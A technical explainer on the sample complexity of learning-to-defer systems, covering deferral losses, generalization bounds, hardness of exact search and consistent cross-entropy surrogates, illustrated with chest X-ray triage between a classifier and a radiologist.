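# How Many Examples a System Needs to Learn When to Defer to a Human: Sample Complexity under Surrogate Losses

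## The deferral problem and what a sample-size guarantee says

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies systems that answer some cases themselves and hand the rest to a human. Training produces a classifier, which gives answers, and a rejector, which decides for each case whether to use the classifier's answer or defer to the human. The term goes back to a 2018 paper by David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced the first training loss for problems with more than two classes that provably leads to the right deferral decisions, given unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of functions. The literature calls whoever receives the deferred cases the expert, but the expert need not be a person. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert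 Deferral* (Mao, 2025) also considers language models that pass uncertain queries to larger ones.

Sample complexity here means how many past cases a system needs to learn when to defer, and how many of those cases need a recorded human decision. Both numbers depend on what counts as an error.

### A chest X-ray and two possible readers

Suppose a hospital runs a program that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia and may send any image to a radiologist. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) compared an AI tool with radiologists on 324 chest X-rays and 14 possible findings. The tool alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%, but the tool was clearly better at spotting some findings, for instance an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and worse on some others. A good rule for dividing the work between them could in principle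 be more accurate than either one alone.

Write x for the case, meaning the image and whatever else the program receives, y for the true answer, and m for what the radiologist decides. The classifier's answer is h(x). The rejector's output r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the radiologist and 0 if the classifier keeps it. Capitals X, Y and M stand for the same quantities before anyone has picked a particular patient. The 0-1 deferral loss on one case is then

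ℓ(h, r; x, y, m) = 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Only one of the two terms can be non-zero, because only one reader answers. Averaged over patients, the loss is the error rate of the human-machine team.

Say the program keeps 700 of 1,000 images and gets 28 wrong, while the radiologist gets 30 of the other 300 wrong. The team's error rate is 5.8%. Comparing the radiologist's 10% error rate with the program's 4% reveals little, since the rejector may have sent the radiologist the hard images. The relevant comparison is with how the program would have done on those same 300. The loss also doesn't count the radiologist's time. Mozannar and Sontag allow an extra penalty for each deferral, but most of the theory analyses the plain error count.

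### The ideal rule

Even for a fixed image the answer can be uncertain, because two patients with indistinguishable X-rays may differ in whether they have pneumonia. Let η_y(x) be the probability that the true answer is y given x, and let

a(x) = P(M = Y | x)

be the probability that the radiologist is right on cases that look like x. As Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, set it out, answering k carries an error probability of 1 − η_k(x) and deferring carries 1 − a(x). The average loss is lowest when every case goes to its cheapest option, so the ideal classifier picks the most probable class and the ideal rejector defers exactly when

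a(x) ≥ max η_y(x),

with the maximum taken over the possible answers y. At a tie either choice is equally good.

Suppose an image has class probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the radiologist is right about it with probability 0.9. The system errs 20% of the time if it keeps the case and 10% of the time if it defers, so failing to defer raises the error probability by 0.1. Deferral regret is the average of such increases over all patients. If images like this one make up 5% of the hospital's work and the rejector keeps them all, while every other decision is ideal, the regret is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or half a percentage point of team error. If the radiologist's accuracy a(x) had been 0.81, the same mistake would have added a tenth as much regret. Near-ties are the hardest cases to get right from data, but mistakes on them add the least regret.

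In the example, the radiologist can reach a(x) = 0.9 only with information beyond the image x. With the image alone, a(x) would be a weighted average of the class probabilities and could not exceed the largest of them, 0.8. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the patient's medical records, which the radiologist may read and the program may not. Real systems also have a second reason to defer, which is that a classifier trained on finite data, or with a limited model, falls short of the ideal one. That reason can weaken as data and models improve, but the radiologist's advantage from the medical records remains.

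### Why rejection at a fixed cost is easier

Classification with rejection, which C. K. Chow studied from 1957 onwards, is an older problem that looks almost the same as deferral. The system may decline to answer, and incurs a fixed cost c whenever it does. The best policy is to answer only if some class has probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. Mao treats rejection as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant cost. Setting c = 0.1 everywhere reproduces the decision in the worked case.

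The equivalence fails once the human's reliability varies. For a chest X-ray experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated radiologists whose accuracy depended on whether the patient had a support device, because patients with one are more likely to have a medical history that the radiologist knows. One simulated radiologist was always right on images with a device and right 70% of the time on the rest. Suppose that half the images show a device and that the classifier's best answer has probability 0.8 on every image. This radiologist errs on 15% of images overall. A rejection rule with c = 0.15 keeps a case only when the classifier's probability is above 0.85, so it sends every case to the radiologist, and the team errs 15% of the time. The ideal deferral rule sends only the images with devices. The team then makes no errors on that half and errs on 20% of the other half, for an overall error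 rate of 10%.

To find those five points, the rejector has to learn a(x) as well as the class probabilities, and the evidence for a(x) comes from human labels, which record the radiologist's decisions on past cases. Each label gives only one yes-or-no observation for estimating a(x), because the deferral loss depends only on whether m equals y. With 100 readings from a group of similar images on which the radiologist is right 90% of the time, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.03. That is enough to tell 0.9 from 0.8 in one group, but a(x) may differ across a great many groups, and the rejector does not know in advance what they are.

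Human labels also transfer poorly between settings. As Charusaie and colleagues note, a hospital that installs a pneumonia system has to learn the strengths and weaknesses of its own radiologists, even if the system has already learned about radiologists elsewhere. Sun and colleagues had a similar problem within their dataset. Up to ten radiologists had read the images, in inconsistent combinations, and modelling each reader separately would have required ten rejectors, each trained on a fraction of an already small dataset. They instead pooled the readings into one composite radiologist, which smoothed over the differences between individuals.

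Mozannar and Sontag think deferral needs more data than rejection. Their error bound for deferral reduces to a known bound for rejection when the human never errs, and it has additional terms otherwise. Comparing two upper bounds is suggestive at best, but the conclusion is plausible because deferral involves an extra unknown function, a(x).

### "Within ε, with probability 1−δ"

The standard sample-size guarantee in learning theory has two parameters, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The sample complexity is a number of training cases n that is enough for training to return a rule with regret at most ε, with probability at least 1−δ. The guarantee assumes that the cases come independently from the population the system will later serve.

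The probability here is over the random draw of the training set, not the outcome for an individual patient. Suppose 100 hospitals each collect their own n cases from the same population, with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05. If the best achievable team error is 6%, then on average at least 95 of them will have a team error of 8% or less. The guarantee gives no bound for the rest, or for a hospital whose patients or radiologists differ from those in the training data.

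"Best achievable" can mean the best of all conceivable rules, which is the ideal rule above, or the best within the model class, the set of functions that training may choose from. One model class is all possible settings of the weights in a particular neural network, and another is all linear rules on a given list of image measurements. A hospital could come within 0.02 of the best linear rule and still be far from the ideal one.

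### Measuring the size of a model class

A larger model class is more likely to contain a good rule, but it also contains more rules that match the training cases by accident, and ruling those out takes data. Theorists measure the richness of a model class in two main ways.

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension applies to classes of yes-or-no rules. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points, some rule in the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Straight-line boundaries in a plane can shatter three points but never four, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear rules on 99 measurements have VC dimension 100. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) restates the classical theorem that a class is learnable in the ε-and-δ sense, whatever the population, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

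The VC dimension d also sets the scale of the sample. For a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training mistakes, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) quotes a sufficient number of cases of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

in general, and of order (d + log(1/δ)) / ε, give or take logarithms, when some rule in the class makes no errors at all. With d = 100, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 the first expression is about 257,000 and the second about 5,200. Neither is a recommendation, since both leave out constant factors, but the proportions are informative. Halving ε quadruples the first number and only doubles the second. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises either by about 2%. Confidence is cheap, in other words, and precision is expensive. In a deferral system the classifier and the rejector both add to d.

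Rademacher complexity replaces the worst case with an average. Take the n training cases, toss a coin to give each a label σ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that agrees best with the tosses. The complexity is the average agreement over many rounds of tossing:

R_n = E [ max over f of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i) ].

For functions with outputs of ±1, a class that can match any pattern of tosses scores 1, and a class with a single function scores 0. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows how to bound this quantity using the VC dimension d, and the usual result is roughly √(d/n). With d = 100, that gives 0.1 at 10,000 cases and 0.05 at 40,000.

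*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), a project to check generalization bounds by computer, gives two reasons for using Rademacher complexity: it adapts to the data, and it works for real-valued losses. The second matters more for deferral, because real systems do not train on the 0-1 loss.

### From training loss to deferral decisions

The 0-1 deferral loss is a count that usually stays the same after a small change to a network's weights, because no decision flips. It therefore doesn't show which way to adjust the weights, and minimising it directly is computationally intractable for most model classes, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes. Training instead minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in that is usually some version of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers that output probabilities. A surrogate is consistent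 if driving its own regret to zero, over all functions, also drives deferral regret to zero. Consistency describes only this limit, and Montreuil and colleagues found that consistent surrogates can still behave quite differently in training, for example in how strongly they push down the score of an expert who was right.

For finite samples, we can use a calibration function ψ, for which ψ(deferral regret) is never more than the surrogate regret. A small surrogate regret then guarantees a small deferral regret, and ψ determines the bound.

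The name is confusing because "calibration" has another meaning in the same literature. A system has probability calibration if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In an example from *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022), if the system gives the expert a 70% chance of being right, the expert should be right in about 70 of 100 such cases. Verma and Nalisnick showed that Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate can be consistent and still produce badly calibrated estimates of that chance.

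Calibrated probabilities and good deferral decisions can each occur without the other. A system that estimates the classifier's chance of being right at 0.55 and the radiologist's at 0.6, when the true values are 0.8 and 0.9, still correctly defers to the radiologist. Now take the simulated radiologist who is perfect on images with devices and right 70% of the time elsewhere. A system that estimates 0.85 for this radiologist on every image is perfectly calibrated, because the radiologist is right 85% of the time overall. But it sends every image to the radiologist, so its accuracy is five points lower than it would be with good routing.

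A guarantee for a system trained on a surrogate therefore takes two steps. The sample size and the Rademacher complexity of the model class limit the surrogate regret, and the calibration function converts that limit into a limit on deferral regret. To find the sample size for a chosen ε, one works backwards. If ψ(t) were t², which is the shape for cross-entropy apart from a constant factor, a deferral regret of 0.1 would require a surrogate regret of 0.01. Statistical error shrinks like 1/√n, so reaching 0.01 takes 100 times as many cases as reaching 0.1. Charusaie and colleagues accordingly arrive at a sample size of order 1/ε⁴ for the cross-entropy surrogate, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε² for minimising deferral mistakes directly. If the model class does not contain the ideal function, part of the surrogate regret, the approximation error, remains however many cases the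 hospital collects.

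## The benchmark: choosing the rule with the fewest training mistakes

The 1/ε² rate applies to an idealised procedure called empirical risk minimisation. Suppose a hospital collects n complete triples (x, y, m). For every pair of a classifier and a rejector in its model class, it counts the mistakes the team would have made on those n cases, then keeps the pair with the fewest. The procedure uses no surrogate, so any regret relative to the best pair in the class comes only from the finite sample. This makes it a natural benchmark for methods that train on a surrogate.

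The search covers pairs because the best team may include a mediocre classifier. The classifier's answers on deferred cases never count, so it can get all of them wrong without adding to the team's errors.

### The bound, term by term

Mozannar and Sontag proved a guarantee for this procedure when there are two possible answers. Write H for the class of classifiers, G for the class of rejectors, L for the average deferral loss, and p for P(M ≠ Y), the human's overall error rate. Let (ĥ, r̂) be the pair with the fewest training mistakes and (h*, r*) the pair in the class with the lowest true error. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

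L(ĥ, r̂) ≤ L(h*, r*) + R_n(H) + R_n(G) + R_{np/2}(G) + 2√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) + (p/2)·exp(−np/8).

This holds for any human and any population of cases. The proof starts from the gap between a team's error rates on the training cases and in the population. A standard theorem bounds that gap, for all pairs at once, by twice the Rademacher complexity of the deferral loss plus √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The deferral loss is a sum of two products. One is 1{h(x) ≠ y}·1{r(x) = 0}, which counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases that are not deferred. The complexity of a product of two indicators is at most the sum of their complexities, which gives the term R_n(H) + R_n(G). This term accounts for choosing a classifier from H and a rejector from G.

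The other product, 1{m ≠ y}·1{r(x) = 1}, counts the human's mistakes on deferred cases. The training data fix which cases the human got wrong, so only the rejector can vary, and its decisions affect this product only on those cases. The bound therefore uses the complexity of G on a smaller sample, R_{np/2}(G). The exponential term accounts for the small chance that the training set contains fewer than half the expected number of human mistakes.

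Half of the confidence term, 2√(log(2/δ)/(2n)), comes from the standard theorem. The other half accounts for the chance that the best pair does worse on the training cases than in the population.

Charusaie and colleagues write the same bound with a 2 in front of both rejector terms. They need the 2 because their rejectors output 0 or 1 instead of −1 or 1, which halves the complexity of G.

For a class of VC dimension d, R_n is at most √(2d·log(en/d)/n), with natural logarithms. With d = 10 and n = 10,000 cases, this bound is about 0.126. If the rejector class also has VC dimension 10, the two full-sample terms add up to 0.252. With δ = 0.05, the confidence term is 0.027, and the exponential term is negligible for a human who errs 5% of the time.

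To get a sample size, leave the human-error term aside for a moment and require the rest to total at most ε. Each remaining square root is small enough once n exceeds a constant times

(d·log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

n appears on both sides, but only inside a logarithm on the right, so the solution is of order (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². Charusaie and colleagues give the rate as log(1/ε)/ε², treating d and δ as constants. The human-error term, as printed, would add a factor of about 1/p.

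### The human-error term

With 10,000 cases and a human who errs 5% of the time, np/2 is 250. On 250 cases the VC formula gives 0.581, about twice all the other terms combined, and the total bound on regret is 0.86. The hospital could do far better without any data by sending every image to the radiologist, for a team error of 5%.

Stranger still, the bound gets worse as the human's error rate falls, then jumps to its best value when the rate reaches zero. At an error rate of 1%, only 50 cases remain, and the formula exceeds 1, the largest value this complexity can take. At zero, the term covers no cases and vanishes.

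The cause is a single step in the proof. Let u be the number of training cases on which the human errs. The sum to bound runs over those u cases, but it is divided by n:

(1/n) Σ σ_i·1{r(x_i) = 1} = (u/n) · (1/u) Σ σ_i·1{r(x_i) = 1}.

The part after u/n leads to the complexity of G on u cases, which is of order √(d/u). The factor u/n is close to p. Mozannar and Sontag carry it through most of the proof and then consider two situations. If u is below np/2, they keep the factor, and it becomes the p/2 in front of the exponential. If u is np/2 or more, as it nearly always is, they replace the factor by 1. The inequality remains true, but it gives away a factor of order 1/p. Keeping u/n gives

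(u/n)·√(d/u) = √(d·u)/n, or about √(d·p/n),

because u is np on average. (Random variation in u cannot raise the average of this expression, since the square root is concave.) The term now shrinks as the human improves, which makes sense: a radiologist who seldom errs leaves few mistakes for a rejector to avoid by accident.

The table compares the two versions for d = 10 and n = 10,000, with the logarithmic factor included.

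| Human's error rate | Cases in the printed term (np/2) | Printed term | Term with u/n kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.228 | 0.085 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 0.335 | 0.050 |
| 5% | 250 | 0.581 | 0.022 |
| 1% | 50 | 1 (the maximum) | 0.008 |

For the 5% human, the total falls from 0.86 to 0.30, nearly all of it from the two full-sample terms. Reaching a total of 0.1 takes about 117,000 cases, and reaching 0.05 takes about 534,000, or 4.6 times as many. The 1/ε² rate alone would give a factor of 4, and the logarithm accounts for the rest.

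The correction also weakens Mozannar and Sontag's argument that deferral needs more data than rejection. If we keep u/n, the human-error term is at most of the same order as R_n(G), which also appears in the rejection bound. Deferral may still be harder, but this bound supports at most a constant-factor difference.

Later work used the loose version. Charusaie and colleagues partly repair it for staged learning, where one trains the classifier first and the rejector afterwards, by capping the term. In the example, the cap lowers it from 0.581 to 0.10. Their bound for joint learning has no cap. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) builds on the original theorem for linear rules and gets a bound that shrinks like 1/√(np). With 30 features, weights of size at most 1, 5,000 cases and a human who errs 15% of the time, this bound allows the true error rate to exceed the training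 error rate by 6.4, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### Why the search is seldom feasible

Counting the mistakes of one pair is easy, but the number of pairs is enormous. Mozannar and colleagues studied nearly the simplest version of the problem, in which there are two possible answers and both the classifier and the rejector are linear. Each rule divides the cases with a flat boundary and gives a different answer in the halfspace on each side.

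They proved that the search is hard even when some such pair makes no mistakes. Unless NP = RP, for any small constant ε, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with error 1/2 − ε, barely better than tossing a coin. NP = RP would give fast randomised algorithms for many problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable. Without deferral, the corresponding task is easy, since linear programming finds a perfect linear classifier in polynomial time whenever one exists.

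The proof uses a human who always answers 0. Suppose the true answer is 1 exactly when a case lies in both halfspaces A and B. The rejector defers every case outside B, and the classifier answers 1 inside A and 0 elsewhere. The deferred cases all have true answer 0, so the human is right about them. Inside B, the true answer depends only on A, so the classifier is right too. Any other guess at the two halfspaces can be turned into a classifier and a rejector in the same way, and together they make the same mistakes as the guess. An efficient method for deferral would therefore also learn intersections of two halfspaces, which Khot and Saket showed in 2011 to be hard.

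That theorem applies to methods that must output linear rules, run on the worst possible data. Particular datasets can be much easier. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For case i, let t_i be 1 if the classifier is wrong and r_i be 1 if the rejector defers, with each 0 otherwise. The classifier adds (1 − r_i)·t_i to the team's mistakes. A linear program cannot contain a product of two variables, but for values of 0 and 1 this product equals max(0, t_i − r_i), which one extra variable and two linear inequalities can express.

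With n cases and d features, the program has 2n binary variables, n + 2d continuous variables and 4n constraints. At 5,000 cases and 30 features, it has 10,000 binary variables and 20,000 constraints. The timing tests in *Who Should Predict?*, run with the commercial solver Gurobi, included problems of that size and others with 500 features and 1,000 cases. The accuracy tests went up to 7,000 cases. Running time rose with the number of cases, which Mozannar and colleagues identify as the biggest bottleneck.

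A hospital could use the method to fit linear rules to the outputs of a pretrained network, but not to train the network itself. Mozannar and colleagues think small linear models are often a sensible choice here anyway, because every training case requires both a human decision and a true answer.

Where the exact search is possible, it can produce fewer errors than surrogate methods. In one synthetic experiment with 10 features and 1,000 training cases, the lowest achievable error was 7.5%. The exact search reached 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for Mozannar and Sontag's cross-entropy surrogate and 17.8% for a new surrogate from the 2023 paper. The exact search's regret was therefore 3.7 percentage points, whereas the two full-sample terms in the theorem alone come to 67 points for classes of VC dimension 10 and 1,000 cases. These results are consistent because the theorem has to cover the worst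 population and the experiment used only one, so figures such as 117,000 cases are best read as safe upper limits rather than forecasts.

### How many cases any method needs

A cleverer method or a better proof might improve on 1/ε². Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which is a number of cases below which every method fails on some population. No published lower bound seems to cover this exact problem, in which the training set is fixed and the human's accuracy varies from case to case. A simple argument proves most of what is missing.

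If a radiologist is always wrong and there are two possible answers, m is the opposite of y and adds no information beyond y. Deferring guarantees a mistake, so any team errs at least as often as its classifier would alone. If the class of rejectors includes the rule that never defers, a method that achieves deferral regret ε with this radiologist also produces a classifier with ordinary regret of at most ε. In the worst case, then, learning to defer needs at least as many cases as plain classification. Mozannar and colleagues use the same construction to extend their hardness result to data that no pair fits perfectly.

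The 1/ε² lower bound is standard for classification. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) credits a version to Kääriäinen, who in 2006 reduced the problem to estimating a single probability. Suppose the probability of pneumonia in a group of identical-looking images is either 0.55 or 0.45. Choosing the wrong answer for the group adds 0.1 to the error rate, and choosing correctly 95% of the time takes about 270 cases. If the probabilities are 0.505 and 0.495, the wrong choice adds only 0.01, but the same reliability takes about 27,000 cases. A class that shatters d points can contain d such groups, each with its own share of the data, so the number of cases needed grows to order d/ε². This matches the upper bound except for the logarithm.

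The always-wrong radiologist example shows what learning the classifier requires, but a similar rough calculation is needed for human labels. Suppose the classifier is known to err on 5% of a group of images, while the radiologist errs on either 4% or 6%. A wrong routing decision adds 0.01 to the group's error rate, and getting it right 95% of the time takes about 1,300 human labels. In general, if the radiologist's error rate is p, the standard error of its estimate from n labels is √(p(1−p)/n). When the n labels are spread over d equally common groups, the regret that the data cannot rule out is of order √(d·p/n). This matches the human-error term with u/n kept, but the calculation produces nothing like the printed version, which grows as p falls.

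Results on related problems mostly agree. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, study a system that must keep its error rate below a set limit within each of two classes while abstaining as little as possible. They show that every method has worst-case excess abstention of at least order √(d/n), and that minimising a count on the training data achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers cases that arrive one at a time and experts with a queue. For T cases spread evenly over K levels, worst-case total regret is at least of order √(KT) once T exceeds K. This is √(K/T) per case, so an average regret of ε requires at least order K/ε² cases.

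The exception is data without noise. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) assumes that some classifier in the class is always right and that abstaining carries a fixed penalty, which corresponds to a human with the same error rate on every case. If that human is wrong at least half the time, the option to abstain does not lower the worst-case risk, which is of order d/n, as in ordinary noise-free classification. If the human is more reliable, the constant depends on finer properties of the class than its VC dimension. But for any fixed class of finite VC dimension, the risk eventually falls like 1/n, so the number of cases needed grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

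## The cross-entropy surrogate for deferral

The exact search is practical only for small linear models. To train neural networks, Mozannar and Sontag replaced the count of mistakes with a version of cross-entropy. They added only one output to an ordinary classifier, for deferral, and one term to its training loss.

### Deferral as an extra class

With K possible answers, the network computes K+1 scores for each case: g_1, …, g_K for the answers and g_⊥ for deferral. The system takes the action with the highest score. During training, the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1,

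p_i = exp(g_i) / Σ_j exp(g_j),

where the sum runs over all K+1 actions. (Without a subscript, p is still the human's overall error rate.)

Each action also has a cost on each training case, c(k) for answering k and c(⊥) for deferring. These costs can be any non-negative numbers. A hospital might assign a higher cost to a missed pneumonia than to a false alarm. Choosing the action with the lowest cost is then a problem in cost-sensitive learning, where some mistakes count more than others.

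Ordinary cross-entropy is −log p_y, which falls as the output for the true answer rises. Mozannar and Sontag extend it to costs by adding up the log-losses of all the actions, with larger weights for cheaper ones:

L = −Σ_i (c_max − c(i)) · log p_i,

where c_max is the largest cost on that case. Subtracting from c_max ensures that no weight is negative. With a negative weight, the loss could fall without limit as that action's output went to zero.

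If only mistakes matter, c(k) is 0 for the true answer and 1 for any other, and c(⊥) is 0 if the radiologist was right and 1 if not. At least one answer is always wrong, so c_max is 1. The true answer therefore has weight 1, the wrong answers have weight 0, and deferral has weight 1 only if the radiologist was right:

L_CE = −log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_⊥.

When the radiologist was wrong, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. When the radiologist was right, the two terms conflict because p_y and p_⊥ cannot add up to more than 1. The loss is then lowest at p_y = p_⊥ = 1/2, where it is 1.39 in natural logarithms. A network with p_⊥ = 0.99 and p_y = 0.005 defers and has a loss of 5.3, even though the team gets the case right. Mozannar and colleagues later criticised the loss for penalising the network when it doesn't fit the true answer, even on cases it defers.

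Mozannar and Sontag also state that L_CE is never smaller than the deferral loss, which is true with base-2 logarithms. If the team errs, some other output is at least as high as the true answer's, so p_y is at most 1/2 and −log₂ p_y is at least 1. With natural logarithms, the loss is only guaranteed to be at least 0.69. Changing the base only rescales the loss, so the same outputs minimize it.

### The minimiser and the consistency proof

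Consistency concerns training with unlimited data and no restriction on the functions. The best outputs can then be found for each x separately. Averaged over the possible values of y and m, the loss at x is

−Σ_k η_k · log p_k − a · log p_⊥,

since the radiologist is right with probability a. The η_k sum to 1, so all the weights together sum to 1 + a. Dividing them by that total gives a set of probabilities, q_k = η_k/(1+a) and q_⊥ = a/(1+a), and the average loss becomes

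(1 + a) · (−Σ_i q_i · log p_i).

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy between q and p, which is lowest when p equals q. The minimiser is therefore

p_k = η_k/(1+a) and p_⊥ = a/(1+a).

Mozannar and Sontag's formula for p_⊥ has only the K answers in the softmax denominator, which must be a misprint, since that ratio equals a. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) call q a dummy distribution because training on L_CE amounts to ordinary classification in an imaginary problem with K+1 classes whose probabilities are given by q.

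For the image with class probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and a radiologist who is right with probability 0.9, the weights sum to 1.9 and the best outputs are 0.421, 0.105 and 0.474. Deferral has the largest output, so the system correctly defers. If the radiologist were right only 70% of the time, the outputs would be 0.471, 0.118 and 0.412, and the system would keep the case. Since every output has the same denominator, the outputs always rank in the same order as η_1, …, η_K and a, and the ideal rule uses only this ranking. Recovering the radiologist's accuracy from the output 0.474 takes a further calculation.

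So the minimiser makes ideal decisions. Consistency also requires that outputs close to the minimum have little deferral regret. The surrogate regret at x is (1 + a) times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, which is zero only if the two are equal. If the system takes action j when action i is best, then p_j is at least p_i, although q_i exceeds q_j by the deferral regret divided by 1 + a. When that deferral regret is large, p must therefore be far from q, and the surrogate regret at x cannot be close to zero. So if the average surrogate regret goes to zero, mistakes with large deferral regret must become rare, and deferral regret goes to zero as well. How fast it falls depends on the calibration function.

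The proof extends to other costs. The average weight on an action is the average of c_max minus the action's expected cost. The average of c_max is the same for every action, so the action with the lowest expected cost has the largest average weight.

Suppose the hospital charges a fee β for each consultation. When the radiologist is wrong, c_max rises to 1 + β, so every wrong answer has weight β. On average, answer k has weight η_k + β(1−a) and deferral has weight (1−β)a. The system defers when a − β ≥ max η_k, which is the correct rule. But training now puts some weight on answers known to be wrong, much like label smoothing, which spreads part of the target over the wrong classes. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work traced poorly fitted classifiers to this term.

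*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) instead uses normalised costs of 1 for a wrong expert and β/(1+β) for a correct one. This brings c_max back to 1 and removes the smoothing. It also changes the rule slightly, so that if a classifier mistake still costs 1, the system defers when a/(1+β) ≥ max η_k. With a fee of 0.12, the example image goes to the radiologist under this rule (0.804 against 0.8) but stays with the program under the additive one (0.78 against 0.8).

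### Other base losses

The construction doesn't depend on the logarithm. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) reaches the same kind of loss by rewriting the deferral loss itself. Let f be the system's action, either an answer or ⊥. A system that defers has not given the true answer, so f ≠ y holds in that case too, and

deferral loss = 1{f ≠ y} + 1{m = y} · 1{f ≠ ⊥} − 1{m = y}.

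If the radiologist is right and the system defers, this gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the radiologist is right but the system answers wrongly, it gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The last term doesn't depend on the system, so training can ignore it. The other two are ordinary classification errors over K+1 classes, one with y as the target and one with ⊥. Replacing both with log-loss gives L_CE, and any other multiclass loss ℓ gives

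ℓ(y) + 1{m = y} · ℓ(⊥).

Charusaie and colleagues give the version for arbitrary costs, Σ_i (c_max − c(i)) · ℓ(i), and prove that it is consistent whenever ℓ is consistent for ordinary classification. They use the same normalising step as above to turn the weights into probabilities q. The problem is then ordinary classification, so a consistent ℓ leads to the most probable class, which is the action with the lowest expected cost.

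One example is the squared loss, ℓ(i) = Σ_j g_j² − 2g_i. Up to a constant, this is the squared distance between the scores and a target with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The deferral version, averaged at x, equals (1+a) · Σ_i (g_i − q_i)² plus a constant, so the best scores are the q_i themselves and no softmax is needed. Training needs only y and m for each case, not the unknown q_i.

Montreuil and colleagues describe a family of base losses with a parameter τ that includes an exponential loss (τ = 0), log-loss (τ = 1), generalised cross-entropy (τ between 1 and 2) and mean absolute error (τ = 2). For τ below 2, a short calculation shows that the best outputs are proportional to the weights raised to the power 1/(2−τ). For the example image, with weights 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the best outputs are as follows.

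| Base loss | First answer | Second answer | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.391 | 0.195 | 0.414 |
| Log-loss | 0.421 | 0.105 | 0.474 |
| Squared loss (raw scores) | 0.421 | 0.105 | 0.474 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, τ = 1.5 | 0.430 | 0.027 | 0.544 |
| Mean absolute error | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five lead to deferral. With mean absolute error, however, the outputs no longer show that the decision was close.

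### Reweighting with α

The log-loss version gives some cases more influence than others. Montreuil and colleagues show that its gradient with respect to the score of a wrong answer k is N·p_k, where N is 2 if the human was right and 1 if not. For the same outputs, the gradient on the classifier's wrong answers is therefore twice as large in cases the human could have handled.

Mozannar and Sontag offer a parameter α ≥ 0 to adjust this. It multiplies the −log p_y term on cases the human got right and leaves everything else unchanged:

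L_α = −(α · 1{m = y} + 1{m ≠ y}) · log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_⊥.

Setting α = 1 gives back L_CE. With α below 1, training puts less weight on classifying examples that the human already gets right.

This moves the minimiser. Suppose that, on images like x, the radiologist is equally likely to be right whatever the true answer is. The average weight on answer k is then η_k · (1 − (1−α)a), while deferral keeps weight a. Solving for a, the system defers when

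a ≥ η / (1 + (1−α)η),

where η is the largest class probability. For η = 0.8, the radiologist needs an accuracy of at least 0.8 when α = 1, but only 0.57 when α = 0.5 and 0.44 when α = 0. If α is above 1.25, the system keeps such images even when the radiologist is always right. Mozannar and Sontag accordingly state that the loss is consistent only at α = 1.

If the radiologist recognises some conditions better than others, α can also change the classifier's answer. For example, if two diagnoses have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and the radiologist is right on 50% of cases of the first and 10% of cases of the second, then setting α = 0.5 gives the diagnoses weights of 0.413 and 0.428, and deferral a weight of 0.32. The second diagnosis has the largest weight, so the system keeps the case and gives that diagnosis, even though it is the less likely one.

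In experiments, an inconsistent α did no harm and often helped. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was always right on the first k classes and guessed at random on the rest. Team accuracy with α = 0.5 was at least as high as with α = 1 for every k, and about half a percentage point higher on average. But this expert is an easy test for α, because on images whose class is clear, a(x) is either 1 or 0.1, and both values of α lead to the same ideal decisions. A radiologist whose accuracy is close to the classifier's would be a harder test.

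To tune α in practice, Mozannar and Sontag suggest training with α = 1 on most of the data, fine-tuning on the rest with each candidate value, and choosing the value and deferral threshold that give the highest team accuracy on a validation set. The validation cases also need human labels, and bounds on the number of training cases don't include them.

### The mixture-of-experts loss

An older loss comes from Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, the first version of the 2018 paper that introduced learning to defer. It treats the team as a mixture of two predictors. With deferral probability ρ, the loss on one case is

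(1 − ρ) · (classifier's log-loss) + ρ · (human's log-loss).

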